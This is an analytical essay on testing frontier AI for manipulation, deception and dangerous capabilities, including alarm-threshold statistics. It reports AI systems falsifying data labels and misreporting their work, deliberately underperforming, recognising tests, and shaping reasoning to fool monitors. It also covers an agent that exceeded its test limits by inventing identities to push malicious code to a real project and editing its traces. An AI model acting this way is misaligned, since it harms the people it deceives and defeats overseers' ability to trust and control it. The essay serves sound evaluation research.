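The eight tactics leave out supplying a lot of information, which may be the most important way models persuade. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims. Tailoring the argument to the individual had only a small effect, and model size was not the main source of persuasive power either.

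Further training for persuasion increased a model's persuasive effect by as much as 51%, and better prompts by as much as 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This makes honest persuasion harder to distinguish from manipulation, because a person may weigh the evidence carefully and still reach a false belief if some of the evidence is false. A judge that looks for appeals to fear and guilt would miss false evidence, which may be one reason why the number of manipulative messages predicted Gemini's success so poorly.

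A persuasion test that relies on prompts could therefore miss much of what an attacker might gain from further training. Personalisation may be another untested route, since studies disagree about it. Akbulut and colleagues note that researchers define personalisation in different ways, and cite work by Matz and colleagues (2024) in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

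A June 2026 study from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders, a much tougher baseline than a set of cards. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is especially important because donors gave up their own money and the canvassers raise money for a living.

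The Gemini studies found no clear effect on donations to campaign groups, but that does not contradict the canvassing result. Gemini argued about a policy, and people were given the chance to donate afterwards, whereas a canvasser is trying to get the donation. A model may be much better at getting people to do something when that is the direct aim of the conversation, so a test should have the model pursue the action described in the threat model.

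### From an experiment to an alert threshold

Google had already used this method to decide whether Gemini 3 Pro was close to its critical level for manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in the UK. Of these, 189 read cards and 421 talked to a model that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The company tested the older Gemini 2.5 Pro the same way.

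Google calculated odds ratios for changes in belief and for willingness to sign a petition or donate. Both models did better than the cards on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, but was not more or less persuasive by a statistically significant margin. Google based its decision mainly on efficacy because its critical level concerns misuse. It concluded that the results were not near the alert threshold and that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level.

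This procedure turns a vague question about manipulation into a score that Google can track across models. But the report does not give the score that would have triggered the alert, so outsiders cannot tell how far below it Gemini 3 Pro was. Google DeepMind's framework also allows the company to change this alert threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, staff assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If they think the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be to update the threshold. That may be sensible when the first threshold was a guess, but outsiders cannot judge the change without knowing what the threshold was.

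The study was also too small to rule out that Gemini 3 Pro is noticeably more persuasive than its predecessor. Even if each model talked to 421 people, the most the figures allow, only about half would have started out opposed to the model's position, leaving around 210 people per model for the measure of flipped beliefs. If about half of those flipped, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the models would be roughly 10 percentage points either way.

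Google assessed manipulation again for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, with its own threat models and independent outside testing. In its summary, the company expressed doubts about other areas but not about manipulation, which suggests that it considered Argon some distance from the critical level. This does not show whether Argon is more persuasive than Gemini 3 Pro.

### Eight weeks of hints and one open conversation

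A model could also try to influence people gradually, without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). A chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

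The most obvious explanation is that the covert chatbot had fewer chances to persuade. It had to wait for economic policy to come up, which may rarely happen when people use a chatbot for other things, while the open conversation was entirely about that topic. The open conversation also let the model present evidence and answer objections, and information seems to be what makes models persuasive. A covert chatbot can't present one fact after another without making its aim obvious.

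Some of the gap may come from participants knowing that a conversation is meant to persuade them. They may pay closer attention to the arguments, or report a larger change because they think the researchers want one. Timing may matter too, since an opinion may have shifted most right after the conversation, while over eight weeks news and other people's views can reverse some of the change. To separate these explanations, researchers could present the same number of arguments openly to one group and covertly to another, then question both after the same delay.

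The result is somewhat reassuring about an assistant that quietly slants its answers, at least on one policy over eight weeks, but not about open persuasion. It also shows that researchers cannot estimate the effect of a long campaign by multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations.

### What the experiments cannot reach

Researchers cannot ethically try to talk someone out of their life savings or into violence, so Akbulut and colleagues used imaginary investments and small bonuses. People may guard their savings much more carefully than a dollar, which would make the experiments overstate the danger. The experiments could also understate it, because real manipulators can spend months building trust, threaten people or exploit a crisis, and no ethics board would let researchers do the same. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google's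 own account of the study, warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Google is looking for ethical ways to test more sensitive subjects, such as deeply held personal beliefs.

The Gemini studies measured beliefs and actions in the same session as the conversation, so they do not show how long the effects lasted. Measuring them again later would be difficult because the researchers explained the deception at the end of the session, as ethics required, and a rating a month later would partly reflect that explanation. An effect that disappears in a day could still matter for a fraud or a vote the next morning, but it would matter much less for a slow change in public opinion.

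Experiments with paid participants also make persuasion easier in some ways. Participants had to exchange at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, and in the policy studies they could not leave the browser window to check what it told them. Outside an experiment, many people would ignore the message, close the window or ask a friend. But the experiments could also understate persuasion, because crowd workers may take a study less seriously than a conversation they have chosen, and people who seek out a chatbot for advice or company may trust it more.

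Averages can hide the people at greatest risk. Suppose a model has no effect on 99% of people but raises the chance of a dangerous decision by 50 percentage points among the remaining 1%. The average effect is half a point. A study with 1,000 people in each group would almost certainly miss this, because its margin of error is more than 4 points for an outcome that about half of them would have anyway. Among 100 million users, the same effect would mean 500,000 extra dangerous decisions. Detecting the effect would require studies of vulnerable groups, where the ethical limits are strictest.

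The nine Gemini studies also tested only text, with one person at a time. They did not cover companionship or romance, mental health, or the use of a model to produce propaganda for other people to spread. King writes that Google plans to test audio, video, images and models that can take actions. Until then, a result below the threshold applies to persuasion by text chat and is only weak evidence about a model that can phone the same person every day.

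### Why Google tracks manipulation and OpenAI stopped

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025. Under the new criteria, it would track a capability if the potential harm was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company argued that many of the problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions. It said it would address the rest by prohibiting the use of its products for political campaigning and by investigating misuse such as covert influence operations.

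Google did the opposite five months later. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company had added a category for models persuasive enough to change users' beliefs. Google added it because people could misuse such a model to cause large-scale harm. It calls the category exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

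Both companies consider how quickly a harm occurs and whether it can be countered, but they disagree mainly about whether a slow harm that society may be able to resist belongs in a framework for severe risks. Google DeepMind accepts in its framework that manipulation causes harm more slowly than some other threats and that society can defend itself against it, so it recommends only moderately strict security for a model that reaches the level, to avoid holding back innovation. OpenAI uses the speed of a harm and the chance of remedying it to decide whether to track the capability at all.

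Some evidence supports OpenAI's position. Eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect, and no experiment has shown a model causing harm on the scale that OpenAI calls severe. A category that includes every form of influence could also distract staff from more immediate dangers, such as cyberattacks. But people cannot always undo a slow harm. A country cannot easily rerun an election after discovering months later that a manipulation campaign changed the result. A company that investigates misuse also sees only what happens on its own products.

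The case for leaving persuasion out has also weakened since 2025. Researchers can now measure at least some of it, and a model that raises nearly three times as much as professional canvassers is doing something people could not already do so cheaply. The evidence does not show that any model is close to causing severe harm, but it does justify continued measurement. Google's study of Gemini 3 Pro needed only 610 people, and even a larger study would cost little compared with training a frontier model. The EU's code of practice also covers harmful manipulation, so a developer that signs it has to consider the subject even if its own framework does not.

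Google's critical level is hard to test for because it involves severe harm, which researchers cannot ethically cause in an experiment. Unless Google decides in advance what other evidence would be enough, a model could reach that level without any test showing it.

### Evidence that a model has crossed the threshold

The experiment would have to show that the model can get people to give up something they value, in several countries and on several subjects, and that it does this much better than skilled humans with the same time and information. A high odds ratio compared with a set of cards would not be enough. Testers would need to train the model for persuasion and give it the tools an attacker would have. They would also need to measure the effect again weeks later, unless the threat is a fraud that takes only minutes.

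Developers could then connect the experiment to real harm by looking at what happens after release. Suppose that in a safe simulation, a model persuades 5% more people to transfer a small sum than a human fraudster does. Police and banks later find criminals using the same model and method, and losses rise faster among people the model contacted than among similar people it didn't. The simulation and the real-world data together would be much stronger evidence of harm than either alone. The developer would still have to estimate how many people criminals could reach and how much each victim would lose before calling the harm severe.

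For example, if a fraud reached 10 million people, the model raised the success rate by 1 percentage point over a human caller's, and each victim lost $5,000, the extra loss would be $500 million. That would be a serious crime wave, but OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. The extra loss would have to be 400 times larger to reach $200 billion, which would require some combination of more targets, a higher success rate and larger losses per victim. A developer that published such a calculation in advance would show outsiders which test result should worry them and give them figures to dispute.

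By this standard, the June 2026 fundraising result is the strongest evidence so far that a model can be better than professionals at getting people to do something that costs them money. But people who donate to a cause they like are not necessarily acting against their own interests. To demonstrate a dangerous capability, a study would have to find the same advantage for requests that people have good reason to refuse.

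## How to test whether a model can deceive people or its testers

In the political experiments of 2025, the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. An inaccurate claim can give people a false belief even if the chatbot was mistaken. To call the claim deceptive, a tester also has to show what information the model had when it made the claim.

### What counts as deception

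Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a program, run the tests and report back. The agent replies that every test passed. The reply deceives the programmer if three conditions hold:

1. The claim is false.
2. The agent had information that it was false, such as a log showing that the tests never ran.
3. The programmer believes the claim because of the reply.

Many tests check only the first two conditions, so they measure attempts at deception, whether or not anyone would fall for them.

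The second condition rules out honest error, but it is hard to show that it holds because a model can overlook a line in a long log. A tester can estimate how often this happens by stopping copies of the run at the same point and asking a neutral question, such as whether the tests ran. Suppose the agent falsely reports success in 10% of runs but gets the neutral question wrong in 4%. If it misreads the log equally often when it writes its report, misreading explains at most 4 of those 10 percentage points. The tester can also check whether the agent sometimes reports a failure that never happened, as a confused model should.

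Role-play fails the third condition because a user who asks a model to play a spy knows that the spy's claims are invented. But if a fraudster tells a model to pose as a bank and a customer believes it, all three conditions hold and the model has deceived the customer. This shows that the model can deceive people and will do so on request, but it is not evidence that the model would lie unasked.

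### Four kinds of test

| Method | Example | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | A user asks a chatbot whether it is human | Propensity |
| Game or simulation | The model plays a character with a secret, or works in a mock company | Ability if the tester tells it to deceive, propensity if not |
| Task with a checkable report | The search tool doesn't work, or one step is impossible | Propensity |
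| Study of real people | People decide whether to believe the model | Success with a real person |

Question benchmarks are easy to run, but a false answer to a question about history may reflect a lack of knowledge rather than deception. AISI avoided much of this problem in RealityTest, a June 2026 benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose their identity when people ask. The true answer is always that the system is an AI. The benchmark covers five languages, in text and speech. A false answer still doesn't show that a user would believe it.

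A tester can have a model play a game with secret roles and count how often it fools the other players. The rules allow lying, so a high score is evidence of skill but not much evidence of what the model does elsewhere. The other players also expect lies, unlike most victims of fraud.

A simulated workplace is better for measuring a model's propensity to deceive, provided that nobody tells the model to lie. AISI has tested whether models would sabotage safety research, in some cases starting the model partway through an act of sabotage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors, and usually did so covertly. Because the testers wrote the opening steps, this result doesn't show how often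 the model would start sabotage on its own.

Only studies of real people can test the third condition. The phishing trials tested it by counting clicks, and the TaskRabbit worker who accepted GPT-4's excuse is a single case of successful deception. A fuller study would randomly assign people to an honest or a deceptive model, ask them afterwards what they believed, and then tell them the truth. The ethical limits are the same as for manipulation studies, so the stakes have to be small.

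### Broken tools and false reports

In one of OpenAI's tests, the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The test counts how often the final answer fails to mention this. A second test, on coding tasks, counts the model's false statements about what it did, which tools it had, what it checked and whether it is still working in the background. Testers can easily check for both problems by comparing the model's answer with the record of the run.

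OpenAI ran the tests on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, then ran slightly updated versions on two smaller models released later in September, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The table shows how many times higher the older model's failure rate was when each model used its maximum reasoning effort.

| Comparison | False coding reports | Unmentioned search failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol against Astra | 4 | 10 |
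| GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-6 Sol (updated tests) | Nearly 8 | Nearly 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna against GPT-6 Luna (updated tests) | More than 3 | Nearly 3 |

These are large improvements, but the ratios don't show how often failures still occur. A tenfold improvement could mean that failures fell from 50% to 5%, or from 1% to 0.1%. OpenAI also chose coding tasks likely to provoke dishonesty, and ran both tests without the standard instructions it uses in its products to discourage dishonesty. The failure rates therefore don't predict how often users will receive a false report.

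A simulation of ordinary work comes closer to that. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use, had each model write the next turn, and had an automated monitor flag misbehaviour of any kind. Serious flags fell from 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34 for Astra. Less serious flags, which include overstated confidence and exaggerated success, fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%.

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming by AI models, tested Astra for three days before release. In one simulation, Astra had to label data for research on the welfare of AI models. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified none in another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. When questioned afterwards about falsified labels, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim to a person or withheld a correction.

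If a model's true rate of falsifying labels is 0.17%, a tester who makes only 100 runs has about an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels (0.9983 to the power of 100). With that many runs, the tester could catch a model like GPT-5.6 Sol but would probably see no falsified labels from Astra.

Some cases fall between error and deception. OpenAI also tests models on coding tasks that they can't complete within the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to describe its workaround openly as a way to bypass the restriction, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code cleanup. OpenAI thinks this fits an increase in motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons towards the conclusion that lets it carry on, but does not consider it proof of deliberate concealment.

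### An agent that invented people

The best evidence of a model trying to deceive a stranger comes from a cybersecurity test that wasn't designed to measure deception. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to reach a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model available only to approved organisations, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

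In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

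The maintainer refused to approve the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI noticed the attack on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour and has found no resulting harm.

The first two conditions for deception clearly hold, because the identities were false and the agent had invented them. AISI's account is less clear on the third. The maintainer rejected the code, but may still have believed that the people urging its approval were real. The incident shows a sustained attempt at deception, but doesn't establish that the attempt worked.

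Nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or to avoid deceiving them. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Some prompts also contained mistakes that made the task look impossible to complete without going out of bounds. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, emphasises the role of such choices in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, replies in the same article that several developers' agents have taken unauthorised routes, even though the companies have billions of dollars' worth of incentives to prevent it.

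The faulty prompts explain only part of the behaviour, because in some runs the agent took unsanctioned actions even though it had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included an unsanctioned action, but this can't be treated as a general rate. The runs were not independent, since some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, and AISI writes that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

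### Whether the agent took its targets to be real

A model that thinks a person is part of a simulation may not be trying to deceive anyone real. *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, an article in the journalist's newsletter Obsolete, quotes written reasoning in which Mythos 5 first ruled out one method because it would cause real harm, then went back and forth about whether it was in a simulation. The model later concluded that "the consequences are genuine" and continued the attack.

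AISI then replayed the incident. It gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the rate of attack did not fall. The model agreed that the attack would be harmful and went ahead, often after wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one. Ordinary confusion should produce some errors in both directions, so this pattern suggests that the task was shaping the model's conclusions. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, but cautions that written reasoning alone can't establish what caused the behaviour.

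Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The behaviour therefore wasn't a one-off, and it depends on the model. But the replays started from a point that had already led to an attack once, so we shouldn't expect the same rate in fresh runs.

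AISI also built a test based on the incident, with simulated websites and people. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly forbade it. Its methods included inventing identities and building trust with useful contributions before offering malicious code. A fact about the victim made no difference to Mythos 5's behavior, but that experiment differs too much from this one to compare the effects directly.

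AISI found that Astra deceived strangers who stood in the way of its task more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra gave users fewer false reports than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both findings can be true because they concern honesty towards different people. A developer that tests only whether a model is honest with its users could miss its deception of others.

### When the model recognises a test

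Astra often reasoned that its surroundings might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its actions. A high attack rate overstates the danger if Astra attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, and a low rate understates the danger if a model behaves well only because it recognises the test.

Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At its highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. In OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding work, the rate was 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models had expressed such awareness in only 0.76% of the original conversations.

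Disguising tests better helps only up to a point. When OpenAI had a model compare simulated runs with the originals, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But Astra still voiced suspicion far more often than the models in the original conversations had. In a separate experiment, AISI placed an agent in an isolated test environment and tried to hide who was running it, but the agent identified AISI by name.

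Test awareness could make a model's observed rate of misbehaviour much lower than its true rate. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate r when it believes a situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction a of tests, the tester observes a rate of o = (1 − a) × r, so the true rate is r = o / (1 − a). Astra's observed rate of falsified labels was 0.17%. If it recognised half of those runs as tests, its true rate would be about 0.34%, still far below GPT-5.6 Sol's. If it recognised 95% of them, the true rate would be 3.4%, and at 99% it would be 17%.

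The correction depends on an accurate estimate of a, but testers count only the awareness that a model puts into words, and a model may recognise a test without saying so. OpenAI compared the models on tasks where neither had voiced suspicion and still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra. That is good evidence that voiced suspicion doesn't explain the whole difference, but it can't rule out an effect from unspoken awareness. Apollo concluded that its own low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because of the awareness it saw and its short testing period.

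OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming" when a model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it, then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Another model reads the first model's written reasoning to find such cases. OpenAI acknowledges that this is an interpretation and doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the action.

### Low scores on purpose

A model that recognises a test of a dangerous skill could underperform deliberately, so its failures are harder to trust, though its successes remain almost as informative. This would affect tests of biology or hacking as much as tests of deception. Developers look for several signs of deliberate underperformance.

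Testers review transcripts for attempts that end without a reason, correct work followed by a wrong answer, or reasoning about the consequences of a high score. Automation lets them do this on a very large scale. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts, picked out by a first scan, for cases in which its models had reached the internet during tests. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar severity. Finding the known cases again is a useful check on the method, but those models had left visible traces such as web addresses, and a deliberately wrong answer may leave none. Reviewers can also find cheating that makes a score too high. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

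Inconsistent scores are another sign that a model may be underperforming on purpose. It may fail easy questions while solving hard ones, or do worse on a dangerous subject than on a harmless one that needs the same skills. Refusals and gaps in the training data can produce the same pattern, so inconsistent scores are a reason to investigate but don't prove deception by themselves.

Developers can also compare versions of a model. A score well below that of its predecessor, or of an earlier snapshot from its own training, needs an explanation. A large jump after a little fine-tuning needs one too, since a few examples are more likely to unlock an existing ability than to teach a new one. Fine-tuning recovered the hidden abilities of password-locked models, but those models did not resist it. AISI has compared ten ways of detecting underperformance in an auditing game, where investigators look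 for a problem that others have planted in a model.

OpenAI acknowledges that the monitors that missed Astra's deliberate underperformance included some built specifically to catch it. The company found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and its models failed difficult mathematics problems when they had to solve them secretly. A scheme that requires a lot of thought should therefore still be visible, but deliberately failing a test may not require much thought.

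Models' written reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence. One test asks models to shape their reasoning on request. With passages of about a thousand tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. If monitorability keeps declining in future models, OpenAI expects to have "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. It has said it will not accept a decline beyond some limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment. Most of these findings concern what models can do rather than what they tend to do, and AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted.

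### What remains of a claim to have ruled out a danger

Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model without the ability always fails the test, and a model with it fails 5% of the time through bad luck or poor tools. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 1.2% (0.01 / 0.81). A developer that accepts a chance of up to 2% can then rule the danger out.

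If there is also a 10% chance that a model with the ability would fail on purpose, such a model fails 14.5% of the time overall (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), and the chance that it has the ability after a failure is about 3.5%. More attempts and better tools can eliminate the accidental failures but not the deliberate ones, so ordinary testing can't bring that chance below 2.4% (0.02 / 0.82), which is still above this developer's limit.

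Fine-tuning the model on the task could reduce the chance of missing a deliberate failure. If it exposed nine out of every ten models that were holding back, the chance of an undetected deliberate failure would fall from 10% to 1%, and the chance that a model has the ability despite failing the test would fall to about 1.5%. These doubts therefore weaken a claim based on fine-tuning less than one based on prompts, as long as the model does not resist the training. The developer still has to estimate how many such models fine-tuning would expose, and experiments on models with planted faults can only suggest an answer.

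The inability argument was attractive partly because it did not depend on the model's good behaviour, but it does once a model can underperform without detection. OpenAI's finding that Astra was below Critical in biology used four low scores, and Astra could hide deliberate failure when told to. The scores may well reflect Astra's real ability, but OpenAI needs evidence about Astra's propensities to show that, and Astra recognises many of the tests that supply this evidence.

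## When remaining uncertainty should raise an alarm

A developer that rules out a danger once its probability falls below 2% needs a reason for choosing 2% rather than 10% or 0.1%. It can find one by comparing the harm from raising a false alarm with the harm from missing a real danger.

### The cutoff

Let p be the probability, given all the evidence so far, that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Let F be the loss from a false alarm, such as a delayed release and the legitimate work that safeguards block. Let M be the net loss from a missed alarm, which is the harm that the safeguards would have prevented minus the loss they would have caused.

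If the developer raises the alarm, the chance that it is mistaken is 1 − p, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p)F. If it does nothing, the expected cost is pM. Raising the alarm is the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed alarm and a false alarm are equally harmful, the developer should raise the alarm when the probability of danger exceeds 50%. If a missed alarm does 50 times as much harm as a false one, that cutoff falls to 1/51, or about 2%. The developer should then take precautions even when the danger is very probably absent.

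M includes only the harm that the precautions would prevent. If an equally capable model is already free to download, restricting a new one prevents little harm, so M is small and the cutoff is high, even if an attack would be terrible.

### How elicitation changes the decision

Suppose that 10% of models like the one under test have crossed the threshold, that the test wrongly flags 10% of those that have not, and that M is 50 times F. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much reassurance a passed test gives.

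Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are not. The test wrongly flags 90 of the 900 and passes the other 810. If it catches 70% of the dangerous models, it passes the other 30. Of the 840 models that pass, 30 are dangerous, so p is 3.6%. That is above the 2% cutoff, so the alarm still applies.

Now suppose better elicitation lets the test catch 90% of dangerous models. Only 10 of them pass, so p is 10 out of 820, or 1.2%, and the developer can lift the alarm. The model, its result and the costs are the same in both cases, so the decision changes only because of the better elicitation. With these numbers, the test has to catch about 84% of dangerous models before a pass is enough to lift the alarm.

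Before any test, p is 10%, five times the 2% cutoff. The developer therefore starts with the alarm on, and a good enough test can turn it off. A developer that leaves the alarm off until a test turns it on is assuming, without evidence, that p is below 2%.

The false-positive rate hardly affects p after a pass. If the weaker test never flagged a harmless model, p would be 3.2% instead of 3.6%. The rate matters much more when the test flags a model. The chance that the model is dangerous is then 44%, because the test flags 70 dangerous models and 90 harmless ones.

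### What a hundred failures can show

A catch rate below 100% is partly due to chance, and a tester can measure that part. Suppose a model fails all 100 independent attempts at a task. The highest success rate still reasonably compatible with this result is the rate r at which 100 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − r)^100 = 0.05 gives r = 2.95%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a close approximation.

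If a model fails all 100 test attempts, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3%. But at a rate of 3%, a user who made 100 attempts would still have a 95% chance of at least one success. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. Ten attempts at each of ten tasks give less information than one attempt at each of 100 tasks, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again for the same reason.

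The bound applies only to the model as the tester ran it. Suppose a developer considers a 5% success rate dangerous. A bound of 3% is below that threshold, but a new scaffold that doubled the success rate could raise the true figure to 6%. Another 900 failures with the old scaffold would lower the bound to 0.3%, but the tester still wouldn't know how the model performs with the new one. The tester therefore needs a separate allowance for the elicitation gap, because the 95% bound doesn't include it.

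The probability that a model is safe depends on how likely the danger was before the test and how well the task represents the real threat, as well as on the test result. A result with 95% confidence therefore does not mean that the model is 95% likely to be safe.

### Growth between tests

Even a perfect measurement goes out of date. If a capability doubles every d months and the developer tests every t months, the capability just before the next test may be 2^(t/d) times its level at the last test. The growth may come from newer versions of the model or from better tools for an old one.

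An alert threshold has to leave room for this growth as well as for whatever the test missed on the day:

alert threshold = capability threshold / (elicitation allowance × 2^(t/d))

The hypothetical model from earlier can handle tasks of up to 24 minutes, and danger begins at tasks of 8 hours. The developer allows a factor of four for weak elicitation and tests every six months.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Total margin | Alert threshold |
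|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 11 times | 42 minutes |
| 2 months | 8 times | 32 times | 15 minutes |

The model is below the alert threshold in the first row and above it in the second. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor, so a modest error in the estimated pace of progress can make a margin far too small. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. That is a reason to recheck any margin set before the change, at least if dangerous abilities are speeding up too.

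A developer can also test more often. With a two-month doubling time, testing every four months instead of six would raise the alert threshold to 30 minutes, and the 24-minute model would pass again.

The formula assumes smooth growth, but a large training run can produce a jump between two scheduled dates. The European Commission's chapter partly addresses this by letting developers trigger quick tests based on events as well as time. These events might include reaching a certain amount of training compute, entering a new stage of development, widening user access or adding new tools.

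### How a set of tests falls behind

The catch rates of 70% and 90% were assumptions. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of what determines such rates and how they change as AI improves.

They place all dangers on a single scale of severity, with tests along it. The sensitivity of each part of the scale is the rate at which its tests detect a system that can reach that level. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level at which any test detects a danger. In their model, tests above the system's true level are always negative, so there are no false positives and the estimate can be too low but never too high.

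If the sensitivity is a constant k, the chance that the estimate falls short of the true level by at least x is e^(−kx). The average shortfall approaches 1/k as systems move up the scale. Bova and colleagues do not treat elicitation separately, but poor elicitation would lower the sensitivity, and in this model halving the sensitivity doubles the average shortfall.

In their illustrations, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the danger threshold is at 5, and AI advances one level per time step. The table compares sensitivities of 2 (strong) and 0.5 (weak), the values that match the results they report.

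| Tests | Chance of missing the crossing altogether | Average delay when detected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | Almost none | 0.5 steps |
| Weak at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Strong up to level 6, very weak above | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak up to level 6, very weak above | 40% | 1.27 steps |

The delay in the last row is shorter than in the second only because it excludes the 40% of cases in which the tests never detect the crossing. Weak tests did fairly well as long as testing continued past the threshold, because each further advance was another chance to detect the crossing. When Bova and colleagues raised the threshold to a level where testing had almost stopped, the chance of missing the crossing rose above 80%.

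The formula also shows that a test's catch rate depends on how far past the threshold a system is. With a sensitivity of 1, tests catch 70% of systems that are 1.2 levels past the threshold and 90% of those 2.3 levels past it, but they usually miss a system that has only just crossed. An evaluator who reports a catch rate of 90% should therefore also report how far past the threshold the dangerous systems were. A catch rate measured on very capable systems will be too high for a new model near the threshold, where developers most need the number.

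Bova and colleagues use the model to compare ways of spending a limited testing budget, and they recommend dividing it between tests around the level that AI seems to have reached and tests at the danger threshold. An evaluator that tests only around the apparent level underestimates it, so it aims the next tests too low as well, and the error grows. If it tests only at the threshold, it can't see the trend leading up to it, and AI could cross the threshold unexpectedly, before anyone has prepared safeguards. It would also miss harm from weaker systems if the threshold turned out to be too high.

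They also simulate a competitive industry in which spending on new tests starts high and then falls. Early spending goes to tests for levels that AI has not reached yet, so the estimates stay accurate for some time. The underestimate grows abruptly once AI passes the last well-funded tests, which happens just beyond the threshold in their example. A good record on past models is therefore weak evidence that the tests are ready for the next one. An evaluator who starts late also has to build more tests in less time, with less information about where to aim them.

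The model by Bova and colleagues rests on strong assumptions. Real dangers do not lie on one line, and some of the worst may come from a combination of abilities, such as long-term planning and deception. Real tests also sometimes give false positives. After examining published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, Bova and colleagues concluded that inferring the sensitivity of tests from such results is still too hard. The model is good evidence about the direction of the errors and about which budgets are unwise, but evaluators can't use it to determine how sensitive their own tests are.

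### From capability to risk

The alarm rule requires M, which a capability threshold doesn't provide. A risk threshold comes closer to providing it because it directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise, by more than a set number of percentage points, the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage.

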